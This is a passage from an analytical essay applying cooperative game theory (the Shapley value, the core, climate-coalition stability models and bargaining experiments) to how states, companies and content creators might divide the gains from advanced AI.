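| BAC 1-11 | 1,315 | £98,142 | £11.13 | £10.14 |
| Comet 4B | 1,128 | £104,849 | £15.07 | £10.83 |
| Boeing 707 | 22 | £117,676 | £162.24 | £12.16 |

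The Boeing 707 pays so much under the Shapley value because only 22 landings share the last £2,236 of the cost. Under the proportional rule, it pays less than twice as much as the smallest aircraft, but aircraft up to the size of the Comet would together pay £114,305 for a runway that would cost them only £104,849 on their own. The Shapley value is in the core here because the cost of adding a user never rises as the group grows.

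The airport case is the best argument that the Shapley value can be practical. With 13,572 players, the number of coalitions has more than 4,000 digits, yet anyone can check the charges with a pocket calculator because what any group needs depends only on the size of its largest aircraft. The gains from AI depend on chips, models, energy and customers in combination, so no such shortcut is available. The charges in the table come from a calculation published in 1977, not from the airport's price list.

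In 1978, Louis Billera, David Heath and Joseph Raanan derived internal telephone billing rates for Cornell University using Aumann–Shapley prices, which extend the Shapley value to very many tiny players. Treating every call as a separate player would be difficult, so they treated calls as a continuous quantity. The price per minute for each kind of call is the average cost of an extra minute as calls of all kinds grow in proportion from zero to their actual level. If an extra minute cost 20 cents during the first half of this growth and 10 cents during the second, callers would pay 15 cents a minute, and the bills would exactly cover the total cost.

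Cornell was an unusual case. Young cites a 1981 study in which 80% of the firms surveyed divided some central costs among their divisions, but Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg, in the same book, conclude that methods from the theoretical literature had so far had little effect on accounting practice. Accountants can be legally liable for their figures, and they need data that others can verify.

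### Paying the sources of AI output

Researchers have more recently applied these rules to AI revenue. A company that uses other people's text or images could set aside part of what it earns and divide it among them according to their contributions. The earliest proposals dealt with training data. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou used the Shapley value to measure how much each example adds to a model's performance.

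*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to everyone involved in making an AI image. The players are the training images, the base model, the work of adapting the model to a style, and the prompt. A coalition's worth is how closely the images it could produce without the other players resemble the final image, as measured by a separate AI model. For example, the base model has no worth in the training stage without data or adaptation work.

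Under this measure, even unrelated images have some similarity, so a useless contribution would earn money. Shi and colleagues therefore cut the weight of small coalitions by a factor of 101 for any contributor whose solo worth is below 0.5. They also reduce payments for contributions made further from the final output, by about 10% for one stage of distance. They chose these settings to match human judgments, and report that the resulting divisions agree with such judgments better than other methods' divisions do. But the changed rule is no longer the Shapley value, so its justification is this match with human judgments, not the theorems that support the Shapley value.

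*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) considers a chatbot that combines several web pages to answer a question. A set of pages is worth 1 if a language model can answer the question correctly from those pages alone, and 0 if it can't. Harris and colleagues reject the Shapley value because it can give a group of creators much less than the group could generate by itself. They instead use the least core, which makes the largest such shortfall as small as possible.

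The shortfall is often large. If two pages each contain the complete answer, each could earn the whole payment alone, but the best compromise gives each only half. When every group of pages is worth either 0 or 1, the core is empty unless some page is a veto player, meaning that no answer is possible without it.

Harris and colleagues tested their method on two collections of questions, with up to 32 pages per question. Since 32 pages can form over four billion sets, they calculated a division from a small number of sets, searched for another set whose owners it underpaid, and recalculated with that set included. They repeated this until they found no more underpaid sets. On one collection, their method took about 2,200 calls to a language model, compared with 8,192 for the usual approach of testing random sets. It left a similar shortfall, and only one set in a hundred fell short by more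 than 0.64.

Asking a language model to guess which sets were underpaid reduced calls to between 64 and 145 but usually left a larger shortfall. It also paid nothing to as many as 47% of the pages that held the full answer. Random testing made the opposite mistake and paid something to 72% of the irrelevant pages. These errors are serious for a publisher who depends on the income.

Small errors in the worths can also have large effects. Suppose that answering a question requires all of the first 16 of 32 pages, and the other 16 are useless. If the evaluator wrongly believes that the other 16 together could also answer the question, it misjudges about one set in 65,000. But the least core then gives half of the payment to the useless pages. The same could happen in an AI treaty if negotiators misjudged a single rival bloc.

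A more basic limitation is that the company isn't one of the players. These methods divide a sum that the company has already decided to share, and the creators bargain only with one another. If the company took part, it would be a veto player. If two pages each contained the answer, the company would be in the same position as the single supplier with two developers, and would get everything in the core and two thirds under the Shapley value. The method of Harris and colleagues also doesn't pay the people who wrote the texts used to train the model, because it counts only the pages that the chatbot consults.

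Anagnostides and colleagues also take the platform's budget as given, but ask whether people will keep contributing. Their earlier guarantee of roughly half the best possible value applied only when every contributor's cost was small compared with the budget. If one contributor could need the whole budget, as a large publisher might, a rule that ignores costs and makes no random choices can do arbitrarily badly. A rule that sometimes picks a single contributor at random can still achieve a third of the best value on average.

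Researchers have tested these formulas in experiments, but creators don't appear to be paid under any of them yet. Platforms such as Bria.ai and OpenLicense already license work for AI, but Shi and colleagues criticise the rules of such platforms as opaque and hard to change. Large payments, such as the $1.5 billion settlement over books, have come from lawsuits.

### Why states face a harder problem

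Engineers in Sweden could estimate the price of a pipe from its length, its diameter and the height the water had to climb, but they still had to decide whether a pump at the edge of a town belonged to the shared system or to the town. Researchers who study chatbots can measure a page's contribution more directly, by removing the page and running the model again. No such test is possible for the gains from advanced AI over the next twenty years, because nobody can observe those years both with and without the chip-making bloc.

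Most of these cases also had an authority that could impose the division. The TVA could assign a cost to navigation without seeking consent, an airport can refuse to let an aircraft land until the airline pays, and a platform can set its own terms. A state that dislikes its share of the gains from AI faces no such authority. The Swedish municipalities are the closest parallel to such a state because they could stay out, and they chose the simplest formula.

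The sums in Sweden were small enough for a town to tolerate an error. The overrun of 4 million kronor came to less than 6 kronor per resident. Population shares would have cost the Malmö group about 47 kronor per resident more than supplying itself. A government might accept such a loss for the sake of good relations, but would hardly accept a permanent disadvantage in military or economic power for that reason. A state that stays out of an AI agreement can also race the others or sabotage their data centres, whereas a town that refused to share a pipeline would only have raised its neighbours' water bills.

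## Agreements among sovereign states and the climate models

If no authority can bind a state, an agreement lasts only as long as each party prefers staying to leaving. Economists have studied this problem longest for climate agreements, where leaving is especially tempting because a country outside the agreement still benefits when others cut their emissions. Eyckmans and Tulkens (2005), in *Optimal and Stable International Climate Agreements*, point out that there is no practical way to exclude the United States from those benefits.

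In the standard model, each country gains from its own emissions and loses from everyone's. Grabisch and colleagues work through an example with four countries. Country *i* gets

αᵢeᵢ − ½eᵢ² − ½βᵢE²,

where eᵢ is its own emissions and E is the total. The values of α are 6, 5, 4 and 3. Pollution harms the first three countries equally (β = 0.05) and doesn't harm country 4 (β = 0). Without an agreement, each country considers only the harm to itself. If all four cooperate, they also consider the harm to one another, and total emissions fall from 15.7 to 11.3.

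| Payoffs | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 11.57 | 6.07 | 1.57 | 4.50 | 23.71 |
| All four cooperate, no payments | 13.41 | 7.91 | 3.41 | 3.08 | 27.81 |
| All four cooperate, with payments | 12.94 | 7.44 | 2.94 | 4.50 | 27.81 |

Cooperation raises the total by 4.11, but country 4 loses 1.42 unless the others pay it, because it cuts its emissions entirely for their benefit.

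### What happens after a country leaves

Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993 and Scott Barrett in 1994 assumed that if one country left, the others would carry on without it. They used two conditions that economists had developed for price-fixing cartels. An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. If Wᵢ(S) is what country *i* gets when the countries in S cooperate, the conditions are

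Wᵢ(S) ≥ Wᵢ(S without *i*) for every member, and Wᵢ(S) ≥ Wᵢ(S with *i*) for every outsider.

These models typically predict that only two or three countries will sign. A larger agreement cuts emissions further, which makes it more attractive to stay outside. In the example, countries 1 and 2 both gain by cooperating, but country 3 would get 2.41 if it joined them and 2.56 if it stayed out.

Chander and Tulkens relied instead on the gamma assumption, under which a departure ends all cooperation among the countries left behind. They proposed payments that give each country

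Wᵢ(no agreement) + δᵢ × (total gain from cooperation),

where δᵢ is the country's share of the harm that one more unit of pollution would do to everyone. In the example, each of the first three countries has a share of one third and country 4 has a share of zero. The first three therefore gain 1.37 each compared with having no agreement. To achieve this, each pays 0.47 to country 4, which ends up with exactly the 4.50 it had before. Under Chander and Tulkens's assumption, no country or group could do better by leaving, so the division is in the core.

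The same four countries can thus have a stable worldwide agreement under one assumption but not the other. This table shows what each country would get if it alone left.

| What the other three do | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stop cooperating | 11.57 | 6.07 | 1.57 | 4.50 | 23.71 |
| Only two harmed countries cooperate | 12.56 | 7.06 | 2.56 | 4.50 | 26.67 |
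| All three cooperate | 13.33 | 7.83 | 3.33 | 4.50 | 29.00 |

The full agreement produces 27.81. That is enough to give everyone what they would get by leaving in the first two cases, but in the third it falls short by 1.19, which no payment formula can make up.

The threat to end all cooperation if country 1 left is hard to believe, because the other three could earn 13.44 by cooperating and only 12.14 by acting separately. According to Eyckmans and Tulkens, Chander answered this objection in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (2003) by showing that farsighted countries have an interest in abandoning an agreement that has become less efficient. But the countries' immediate interests in the example support the middle case better. If country 1 left and there were no payments, country 4 would gain 0.89 by leaving too, while countries 2 and 3 would still prefer to cooperate with each other.

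Payments can change this. Johan Eyckmans and Michael Finus proposed giving each member of a smaller agreement what it could get by leaving while the others carried on, plus a share of anything left over. Countries 2, 3 and 4 earn 13.44 together, and the amounts they could each get by leaving add up to 13.19, so they could use this method to stay together without country 1. Country 1 could then expect 13.33 from leaving the full agreement instead of 12.56. Payments that hold a small agreement together can therefore make a worldwide one harder to sustain.

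### Simulations with six regions

*Simulating coalitionally stable burden sharing agreements for the climate change problem* (Eyckmans and Tulkens, 2003) applies a version of Chander and Tulkens's formula to a model of the world economy and climate. The following figures for six regions come from an earlier version of the paper, *Simulating with RICE Coalitionally Stable Burden Sharing Agreements* (Eyckmans and Tulkens, 1999). They compare consumption under full cooperation and under no cooperation over more than two centuries, discounted to 1990 and given in billions of 1990 dollars.

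| Region | Share of the total gain | Gain without payments | Payment received | Gain with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6% | −14 | 248 | 234 |
| Japan | 3.1% | 114 | 14 | 128 |
| European Union | 7.9% | 276 | 57 | 333 |
| China | 8.8% | −934 | 1,304 | 370 |
| Former Soviet Union | 1.7% | −340 | 412 | 72 |
| Rest of the world | 72.9% | 5,096 | −2,035 | 3,061 |

China loses without payments because it can cut emissions cheaply, and so has to cut a lot, but expects little damage from climate change. With the payments, every region gains, and no coalition could do better by leaving.

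In this version, the poorest countries pay the United States. The rest of the world would suffer most of the damage, so it gains most from an agreement and can afford to pay the others to join. Eyckmans and Tulkens acknowledge that people might object to this, but argue that the result should be compared with having no agreement. In the 2003 version, the United States, Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union pay, and the rest of the world receives money. Both versions divide the gain by the same principle, so the reversal must come from changes in the model or its data.

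If negotiators used this formula for AI safety, countries with a lot to lose from a disaster and little to gain from the technology might have to pay developers to be careful. That conflicts with the view that those who impose a risk owe compensation. The formula starts from what each party could get if it were free to impose the risk, so it can keep the parties in an agreement even if the terms are unfair.

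Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens (2010), in *Efficiency vs. stability of climate coalitions*, tested both kinds of stability on an updated version of the model. Without payments, 18 of the 63 possible coalitions could do better on their own than under full cooperation. With payments, none could, if a departure ended all cooperation among the others. If the others kept cooperating, an agreement among all six regions couldn't satisfy every region, even with payments. Without payments, only an agreement between the United States and the European Union was both internally and externally stable.

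The two versions also differ on which partial agreements could last. Eyckmans and Tulkens reported in 2005 that the United States, the European Union, China and the rest of the world could form a stable agreement with suitable payments. It would achieve 94.5% of the gain from full cooperation, compared with 2.9% for an agreement between Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union. Bréchet and colleagues found that the first agreement couldn't be stable, but that it could be if Japan and the former Soviet Union replaced the European Union. The revised agreement would raise world welfare almost as much. Because the European Union expects large damages, its membership would require the other members to cut emissions more. An AI agreement might similarly be easier to sustain without the most cautious government, although that government's citizens would still bear the risk.

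Results from other climate models are mixed. *The incentives to participate in and the stability of international climate coalitions* finds that a worldwide agreement could benefit every country if countries made suitable payments to each other, but that neither this agreement nor any smaller one with a significant effect appears stable. Lessmann, Eyckmans and colleagues reach a more positive result by designing the payments to discourage free riding.

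### Joining one at a time

Most of these models compare finished agreements and leave out how countries reached them. Grabisch and colleagues let countries join or leave one at a time. At each step, a country may move if that immediately raises its own payoff, and countries that would gain more are more likely to move first. The process usually ends when no country wants to move.

A generalised Shapley value determines each country's payment. Each country receives what it adds to the group's worth when it joins, minus what the group loses if it later leaves. The average payments would equal the ordinary Shapley value if every country joined and every order of joining were equally likely, but here some orders are more likely than others, and some never occur.

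In the four-country example, the process always ends with an agreement between two of the three harmed countries. If country 1 starts and country 2 joins, country 1 receives 11.57 and country 2 receives 6.49. If country 2 starts and country 1 joins, country 1 receives 11.99 and country 2 receives 6.07. Whoever joins second gets the entire gain of 0.42, so a country that knew which order would determine the payments would want to wait for the other to start.

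Grabisch and colleagues then add a penalty for leaving, such as damage to a country's reputation. If the penalty is at least 1.42, which is what country 4 would gain by leaving the full agreement, no country leaves and the full agreement is stable. However, the countries reach it only if country 4 signs first, which has a probability of 19%. Otherwise, two harmed countries sign and the process stops, because a penalty for leaving gives outsiders no reason to join.

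When country 4 signs first, the average payments are 12.94, 7.44, 2.94 and 4.50, the same as under Chander and Tulkens's formula. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries should prefer this route, since it benefits the first three and doesn't hurt country 4. But if the payments stopped, country 4 would have 3.08 and couldn't leave without bearing the exit cost. A state in that position would be wise to insist that the exit cost apply only while the others keep paying.

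Payments also reduce the exit cost needed to keep countries in an agreement. Under Chander and Tulkens's formula, each harmed country would gain only 0.40 by leaving while the others stayed, and country 4 would gain nothing. An exit cost of 0.40 would be enough to stop any single country from leaving, compared with 1.42 without payments.

### Paying partners while the leader still needs them

In the 1999 climate simulation, cooperation costs more than it saves until 2100. Eyckmans and Tulkens concluded that countries couldn't make the payments at the start, because they can't borrow against gains that far in the future. An agreement on AI could have the further problem that one party becomes much stronger before the gains arrive.

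Leon Petrosjan and Georges Zaccour proposed a time-consistent Shapley value for sharing the cost of reducing pollution in 2003. They spread each country's payments over time so that, at every date, what it can still expect equals its Shapley value in the game that remains. If φᵢ(*t*) is that value from period *t* onwards, and we ignore interest, the payment in period *t* is

φᵢ(*t*) − φᵢ(*t* + 1).

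Grabisch and colleagues explain that the method assumes everyone stops cooperating if any country leaves. No single country then has a reason to leave, because its remaining payments are worth at least what it could earn alone.

To apply this to AI, suppose that the leading developer and its home state (A), the chip-making bloc (B) and the rest of the world (C) can together earn 100 in each of two decades. If A and B work together in the first decade, A learns to make good chips, and in the second decade it can earn 90 alone, 96 with B, 94 with C and 100 with both. If they don't work together, A stays dependent on B and the worths are the same as before.

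| Shapley payments | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both decades together | 112 | 72 | 16 |
| Second decade | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| First decade (the difference) | 17 | 69 | 14 |

Over both decades, each party gets twice its original Shapley value. But if the parties split the gains 56, 36 and 8 in each decade, A would leave after the first, because it could then earn 90 alone. B therefore has to collect 69 of the first decade's 100, while A still needs B's chips.

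This may be impossible if most of the gains come late. Suppose the three parties can earn only 10 in the first decade, with every group's worth reduced in proportion, and 100 in the second. By the same calculation, B and C should receive 43.4 in the first decade, so A would have to find another 33.4. It could borrow the money, or give its partners data centres on their own territory or shares in the company. Promises to pay later would be worth little, because A would have no reason to keep them once it no longer needed its partners. Shares have a similar weakness if A's government could cancel them. B might instead refuse to teach A how to make chips, which would protect B's position but could slow the project.

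Like the ordinary Shapley value, the time-consistent value is outside the core here. It also makes a division last by adjusting it as power changes, so C's share falls to 2 just when A becomes most able to pay.

### Withholding access from those who leave

An agreement on AI safety has much in common with one on climate. If the leading developers slow down and reduce the risk of a disaster, countries that didn't sign are safer too. Those countries can also use the slowdown to catch up.

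In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing AI firms, both can choose to hold back now to avoid a future race. Chander and Tulkens similarly assume that cooperation ends after a departure. The threat of a race is credible unless the risk of disaster is so high that racing is no longer an equilibrium, in which case each firm has its own reason to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for some time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An agreement would therefore have a large gap if inspectors checked only released models.

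Access to AI models differs from safety and a stable climate because the owner can withhold it. Climate economists have proposed linking emission cuts to other benefits that members could similarly deny to outsiders, such as trade or joint research. In the four-country example, suppose that each country that cooperates with at least one other also gets access to AI models, which is worth 1.5 to it. Every country would then join, regardless of which signed first and even without payments. Losing access works like an exit cost, but the prospect of gaining it also attracts outsiders. With Chander and Tulkens's payments, access worth just over 0.40 would be enough to keep any single member from leaving.

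This sanction works only if the models' owner is willing to lose a customer and the country that leaves has no good substitute, such as a free model that is almost as capable. Withholding medical systems could hurt patients who had no say in their government's decision to leave.

The threat is weakest against the leader, which can't lose access to its own models. Its partners would have to withhold chips, energy or customers, and these matter less as the leader becomes self-sufficient. In the two-decade example, A would lose only 5 of its 95 if B and C both cut it off in the second decade.

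## What people accept in bargaining experiments

Models of climate agreements assume that countries compare payoffs and stay or leave accordingly. Experimenters can test whether people bargain this way by showing them what each coalition is worth and giving them real money to divide. They can also ask people with no stake in the outcome which division would be fair. Both kinds of evidence matter for AI because governments and companies would negotiate an agreement and voters would judge it.

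### Six Swedish water planners

In November 1979, six Swedish municipal planners met in Malmö to divide the cost of the water system that Young and colleagues had studied. *A Gaming Experiment on Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Stahl, 1980) describes the experiment. Stahl assigned each planner one of the six groups of municipalities by lot and showed them what every coalition would pay. Each planner received in cash what their group would pay alone, scaled down to one krona (then about 25 US cents) per million, and could keep anything they saved. A coalition became final once it had gone unchanged for ten minutes.

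Malmö and Trelleborg joined after three minutes and split their saving equally. Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund could save 16.61 million together but disagreed about how to divide it. Helsingborg suggested that each pay about 9 million, which would have saved Kävlinge only 1.9 million. If they had split the saving equally instead, Helsingborg would have paid 11.54 million and Kävlinge 5.37 million. After eight minutes they compromised by dividing the cost in proportion to what each would have paid alone.

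Ängelholm then tried to join these three, but it would have increased their saving by only 0.26 million. One player said that real municipalities would never enlarge their group for so little, because larger groups are always troublesome. Stahl extended the last ten minutes to fifteen, but nobody changed their position. The game ended with two coalitions and Ängelholm alone, at a total cost of 88.62 million instead of the 83.82 million possible if all six had agreed. The planners had achieved four fifths of the possible saving.

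The cost table helps explain why they got stuck. Adding Ängelholm to the group of three would have saved 0.26 million, and merging the two coalitions without Ängelholm would have saved 0.21 million, but bringing all six together would have saved 4.80 million. Anyone who looked only one step ahead saw little to gain. An AI agreement could stall in the same way if most of its benefits, such as a worldwide safety standard, appear only when the last bloc joins.

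Summed over all six groups, the planners' payments differed from the Shapley value by 6.1 million, from the nucleolus by 7.9 million and from the engineers' method by 12.3 million. These figures favour the Shapley value only slightly, because the missed saving alone accounts for a difference of at least 4.8 million from any division of the full agreement. The payments differed from a division by population by 55.9 million, but Stahl had left population and water demand out of the instructions to keep the game simple, so the planners had no figures for the formula that the real municipalities had chosen.

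### Longer games with the same costs

Stahl (1981, *Cost Allocation in Water Resources*) repeated the game with three groups of six, almost all of them young scientists at an international research institute in Austria. They first heard an hour's lecture on the rules and then had up to 90 minutes to bargain. In two groups, each player also received a one-page report arguing for a different rule, but the players glanced at the reports and then apparently ignored them. Two groups played for money in proportion to their savings, with about 250 Austrian schillings at stake in each game. The third competed for a single prize.

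All three groups reached a full agreement after 59 to 79 minutes. The table compares two of their divisions with the planners' result and with three rules, in millions of kronor.

| Division | Malmö | Helsingborg | Ängelholm | Lund | Trelleborg | Kävlinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners, 1979 (no full agreement) | 19.12 | 10.53 | 21.95 | 9.91 | 20.29 | 6.82 |
| Scientists, single prize | 17.83 | 9.85 | 21.02 | 9.15 | 19.68 | 6.29 |
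| Scientists, no reports | 18.42 | 10.84 | 20.65 | 9.65 | 19.59 | 4.67 |
| Shapley value | 16.94 | 10.71 | 20.01 | 10.37 | 19.18 | 6.61 |
| Nucleolus | 18.32 | 12.06 | 20.35 | 8.61 | 19.49 | 5.00 |
| Equal savings | 16.68 | 12.95 | 17.82 | 11.75 | 17.85 | 6.78 |

The Shapley value was closest to the division in the single-prize group, at a distance of 4.8 million, and the nucleolus was closest in the group without reports, at 3.1 million. Equal savings was more than 12 million away from both groups' divisions. Players often split the gain from each merger equally, but the whole saving was still divided very unequally because the groups that merged first had already taken most of it.

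The three divisions were also in the core. Four earlier games had produced divisions outside it, if we count Stahl's estimate of what the Swedish planners would have agreed on given more time. In that estimate, Helsingborg would have paid 9.70 million, less than the 9.85 million it adds to the total cost. Stahl suspects that the lecture caused the change, because it explained that each party should at least cover the cost it adds. That condition is much easier to check than whether any of 62 smaller coalitions could do better by leaving. Stahl therefore proposed giving each party its own highest and lowest reasonable payment instead of a formula. But these limits can be far apart, as Kävlinge's were at 10.91 and 0.82 million.

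Ängelholm's savings depended heavily on the negotiators, so no formula based only on the cost table could predict them. In each group of scientists, the other five players had more or less agreed among themselves before they settled with Ängelholm. From the same position, it saved 0.93 million in one game, 1.30 million in another and 3.30 million in the third, where its player insisted on being treated as one of two parties because nobody else could block the full agreement alone. The Shapley value would have given it 1.94 million and the nucleolus 1.60 million.

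### Strong players and bargaining procedures

The laboratory evidence begins with a 1954 study by Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering, one of the first experiments in economics. They assigned people roles in cooperative games and let groups of four to seven bargain face to face. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) reports that the players often divided the money equally and that powerful players rarely took advantage of their position.

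In 1977, Murnighan and Roth studied a game like the one with a supplier and two interchangeable developers, in which the core gives the strong player everything and the Shapley value gives that player two thirds. They varied whether the players could exchange messages and whether they learned of one another's payoff decisions, two things that neither the core nor the Shapley value takes into account.

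More recent work shows that procedures do matter. Nash, Nagel, Ockenfels and Selten (2012) had three players bargain for 40 consecutive rounds. In each round, one player gained the right to divide the money and either kept the largest share or divided it all equally. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, point out that this departs from every standard rule whenever the player in charge isn't the strongest. Players also responded to aggressive demands with aggressive demands of their own. In AI negotiations, the right to draft the agreement could therefore be valuable, even to a party with little else to offer.

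*An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) compared two procedures that should both give players their Shapley values on average. In Hart and Mas-Colell's, a randomly chosen player proposes a division. In Eyal Winter's, players take turns stating how much they want for joining. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure was better at getting everyone to cooperate, while Winter's led to divisions that better reflected the players' bargaining power.

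The same team then relaxed the rules of both procedures in *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025). Under the looser rules, all the players reached an agreement significantly more often and wasted less of the possible gain, and the difference between making offers and making demands largely disappeared. The paper also finds that players who could chat freely divided the money equally more often than those who couldn't. If this carries over to diplomacy, letting the parties talk may achieve more than a carefully designed bidding procedure, and the result may be more equal than the Shapley value.

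AI agents have played similar games. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bachrach, Everett and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave each agent a fraction of the resources that a task required. The agents had to form a team with enough resources and agree on how to share a reward of 1. If they failed to agree, a randomly chosen agent made the next proposal. They learned by trial and error, and each tried only to increase its own reward. Their rewards came close to the Shapley value, although nobody had taught them to be fair. This suggests that the Shapley value can describe bargaining power as well as fairness, at least in games where a team either succeeds or fails. Agents that have learned from human text might bargain differently, for instance by copying the human habit of splitting rewards equally.

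### What impartial judges consider fair

De Clippel and Rozen recruited 286 judges at Brown University between 2013 and 2018 to find out what people think is fair when they have nothing to gain. In one version, three other participants answered trivia questions to earn objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel, that had value only when combined with somebody else's objects. The judges saw what each combination was worth and divided the total, which ranged from $30 to $90, among them. The judges earned a dollar per decision whatever they chose, and the three recipients received the amounts from one randomly selected decision. In another version, the recipients got the same objects by chance. In a third, the judges divided the imaginary earnings of three musicians who could perform as duos or as a trio.

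Two of the seven games are especially relevant to AI. One has an indispensable player with two interchangeable partners, and the other has a null player. The table shows the average percentage of the total that these players received. It excludes 12 judges who divided the money unequally even when all three players were identical.

| | Indispensable player | Null player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 33% | 33% |
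| Judges, objects earned in a quiz | 44% | 19% |
| Judges, objects assigned by chance | 46% | 22% |
| Judges, musicians | 54% | 16% |
| Shapley value | 67% | 0% |
| Core and nucleolus | 100% | 0% |

On average, the judges treated identical players equally and paid more to those who contributed more. They also came close to additivity. For example, when the total in the quiz version rose from $40 to $70 and nothing else changed, each player's average payment rose by about $10. But they clearly rejected the null player condition. De Clippel and Rozen show that in three-player games like these, the only rules that meet Shapley's other three conditions are the mixes of the Shapley value and equal division described earlier. The average weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both versions with objects and 0.61 in the version with musicians.

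Such mixtures described 93% of the judges in the quiz version better than the nucleolus or a version of Dutta and Ray's solution did. The comparison somewhat favours the mixtures, because they include equal division and have a weight that can vary from person to person. The results from the chance version are more surprising, because the judges rewarded players for a strong position they got by pure luck. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that the judges may have treated the quiz results as luck too, because they didn't know how hard the questions were.

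In the running example, these weights would give the leading developer and its home state (A) between 42 and 47, the chip-making bloc (B) about 35, and the rest of the world (C) between 18 and 24. A and B would get at most 82 together, although they could earn 96 without C. If a group of poor countries that contributes nothing joined as a fourth player, it would get between 10 and 16. So impartial judges would probably support a much larger share for outsiders than A and B would accept if they could leave.

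People's judgments become less orderly when players can also earn something alone. D'Eon and Larson hired American workers through an online platform to divide 60 pieces of gold among three fictional characters in a video game. Removing careless answers left 75 judges in one experiment and 74 in another. At least a third of the judges in the first experiment chose equal division in every game. The others gave more weight to what players could earn alone than the Shapley value does.

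For example, the Shapley value is 30, 15 and 15 in two of the games. In one of them, the players can earn 40, 10 and 10 alone, and 14 of the 75 judges chose a division close to those amounts. In the other, the strongest player can earn only 15 alone and gets more of its advantage from partnerships, and only three judges chose a division that unequal.

These judges also violated additivity. If all three players can earn 5 more alone but every larger group earns the same, an additive rule that treats identical players equally must leave the division unchanged. The judges left it unchanged in only 258 of 444 comparisons, and 182 of those came from people who always divided equally. They gave a null player nothing in just 11% of cases. But they usually respected symmetry, and when one player contributed at least as much as another to every group, they rarely paid that player less.

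The Shapley value already rewards A for building chip factories that it doesn't need. The attention to solo earnings in these experiments suggests that the public might reward A even more, since what a country can do by itself is easier to see than what it adds to various partnerships.

### From small stakes to states and companies

The sums in these experiments were tiny. The saving that the Swedish planners turned down was worth about six US cents in the game, so they may not have cared. But the player who explained the refusal was talking about the real sum of 260,000 kronor. Including Ängelholm would have raised the three groups' saving by 1.6%, and including C raises what A and B can earn by 4.2%. If A and B expected to lose more than that through delays and concessions in negotiating with the rest of the world, they might not bother.

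The stakes in these experiments are also small. A strong player who accepts an equal division of $40 gives up a few dollars, whereas A would give up almost a quarter of all the gains from transformative AI by accepting a third instead of its Shapley value. One of d'Eon and Larson's judges mentioned that players of online games usually share their loot equally, but d'Eon and Larson think people might be more calculating about a merger between companies. Powerful parties would therefore probably give away less than the experiments suggest.

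Who takes part also matters. Stahl had predicted that members of each coalition in the Swedish game would pay equal amounts, partly because students often choose such simple solutions, but the planners preferred more complicated ones. He also believed that students care more about doing better than others, while business people and civil servants bargain more cooperatively. That would make experienced negotiators a better guide to commercial agreements. But governments competing for military or technological power may resemble the students, because they also care about doing better than one another.

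The experimenters also removed some of the hardest problems. Players usually had the same correct table of what each coalition was worth, nobody could break a final agreement, and players who were left out couldn't harm the others. Even so, Ängelholm's saving in one game was more than three times its saving in another. If the parties to an AI agreement also disagreed about the table, the range of possible outcomes would presumably be even wider.

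Impartial judgments may be a better guide to what voters would consider fair in a dispute between other countries. But voters in A's home state wouldn't be impartial about C's share, because part of it would come out of their own.

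## Proposals for sharing the gains from AI, read as division rules

Politicians, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to share the gains from AI, but none of the main proposals derives shares from the core, the Shapley value or the nucleolus. Some set a percentage, and others give no figure. We can still ask what each one divides, who receives it, and whether the leading developer with its home state (A) and the chip-making bloc (B) would do better by leaving out the rest of the world (C).

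### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. They measure a company's annual profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their illustrative rates work like tax brackets:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Donation from the profit in this bracket |
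|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of gross world product, and Saudi Aramco was the only company above the first threshold. If a company earned $5 trillion in 2060 and gross world product were $268 trillion, it would owe $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law lets directors sign because such profits are unlikely and the expected cost is therefore low. If the directors put the chance of earning that $5 trillion at 1%, the expected payment would be less than $5 billion.

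The clause divides one company's profits between its owners and recipients whom it doesn't name. O'Keefe and colleagues favour worldwide distribution but leave open whether to pay every state equally, pay every person equally or give poorer states more. Recipients need not have contributed anything, so the clause doesn't satisfy the null player condition. The percentage a company gives away also rises with its profits, whereas all three rules leave the percentages unchanged if every coalition's worth grows in the same proportion. But O'Keefe and colleagues require that a company always keep more when it earns more, which is close to aggregate monotonicity, a property of the Shapley value.

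A company could owe less by splitting up. If its profits were 2% of gross world product, it would owe about a tenth of them, but two companies with 1% each would owe less than a hundredth of theirs. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by applying the clause to a company's affiliates as well. Donations would still be smaller if the profits went to separate rivals. Three developers that each earned 0.9% of gross world product would donate less than 1% of their combined profits, while a single company with the same total would donate 13%.

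Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask when companies would sign. In their model, companies race to build transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. If *s* is the winner's level of safety, the world avoids a disaster with probability *s*. The winner then gets *s* and each loser gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* measures how bad it is to lose to a rival compared with a disaster. If the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses

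*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead over the second-best company. For example, if *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the chance of avoiding a disaster is only 40%. With two companies, the winner can expect 0.4 and the loser 0.2.

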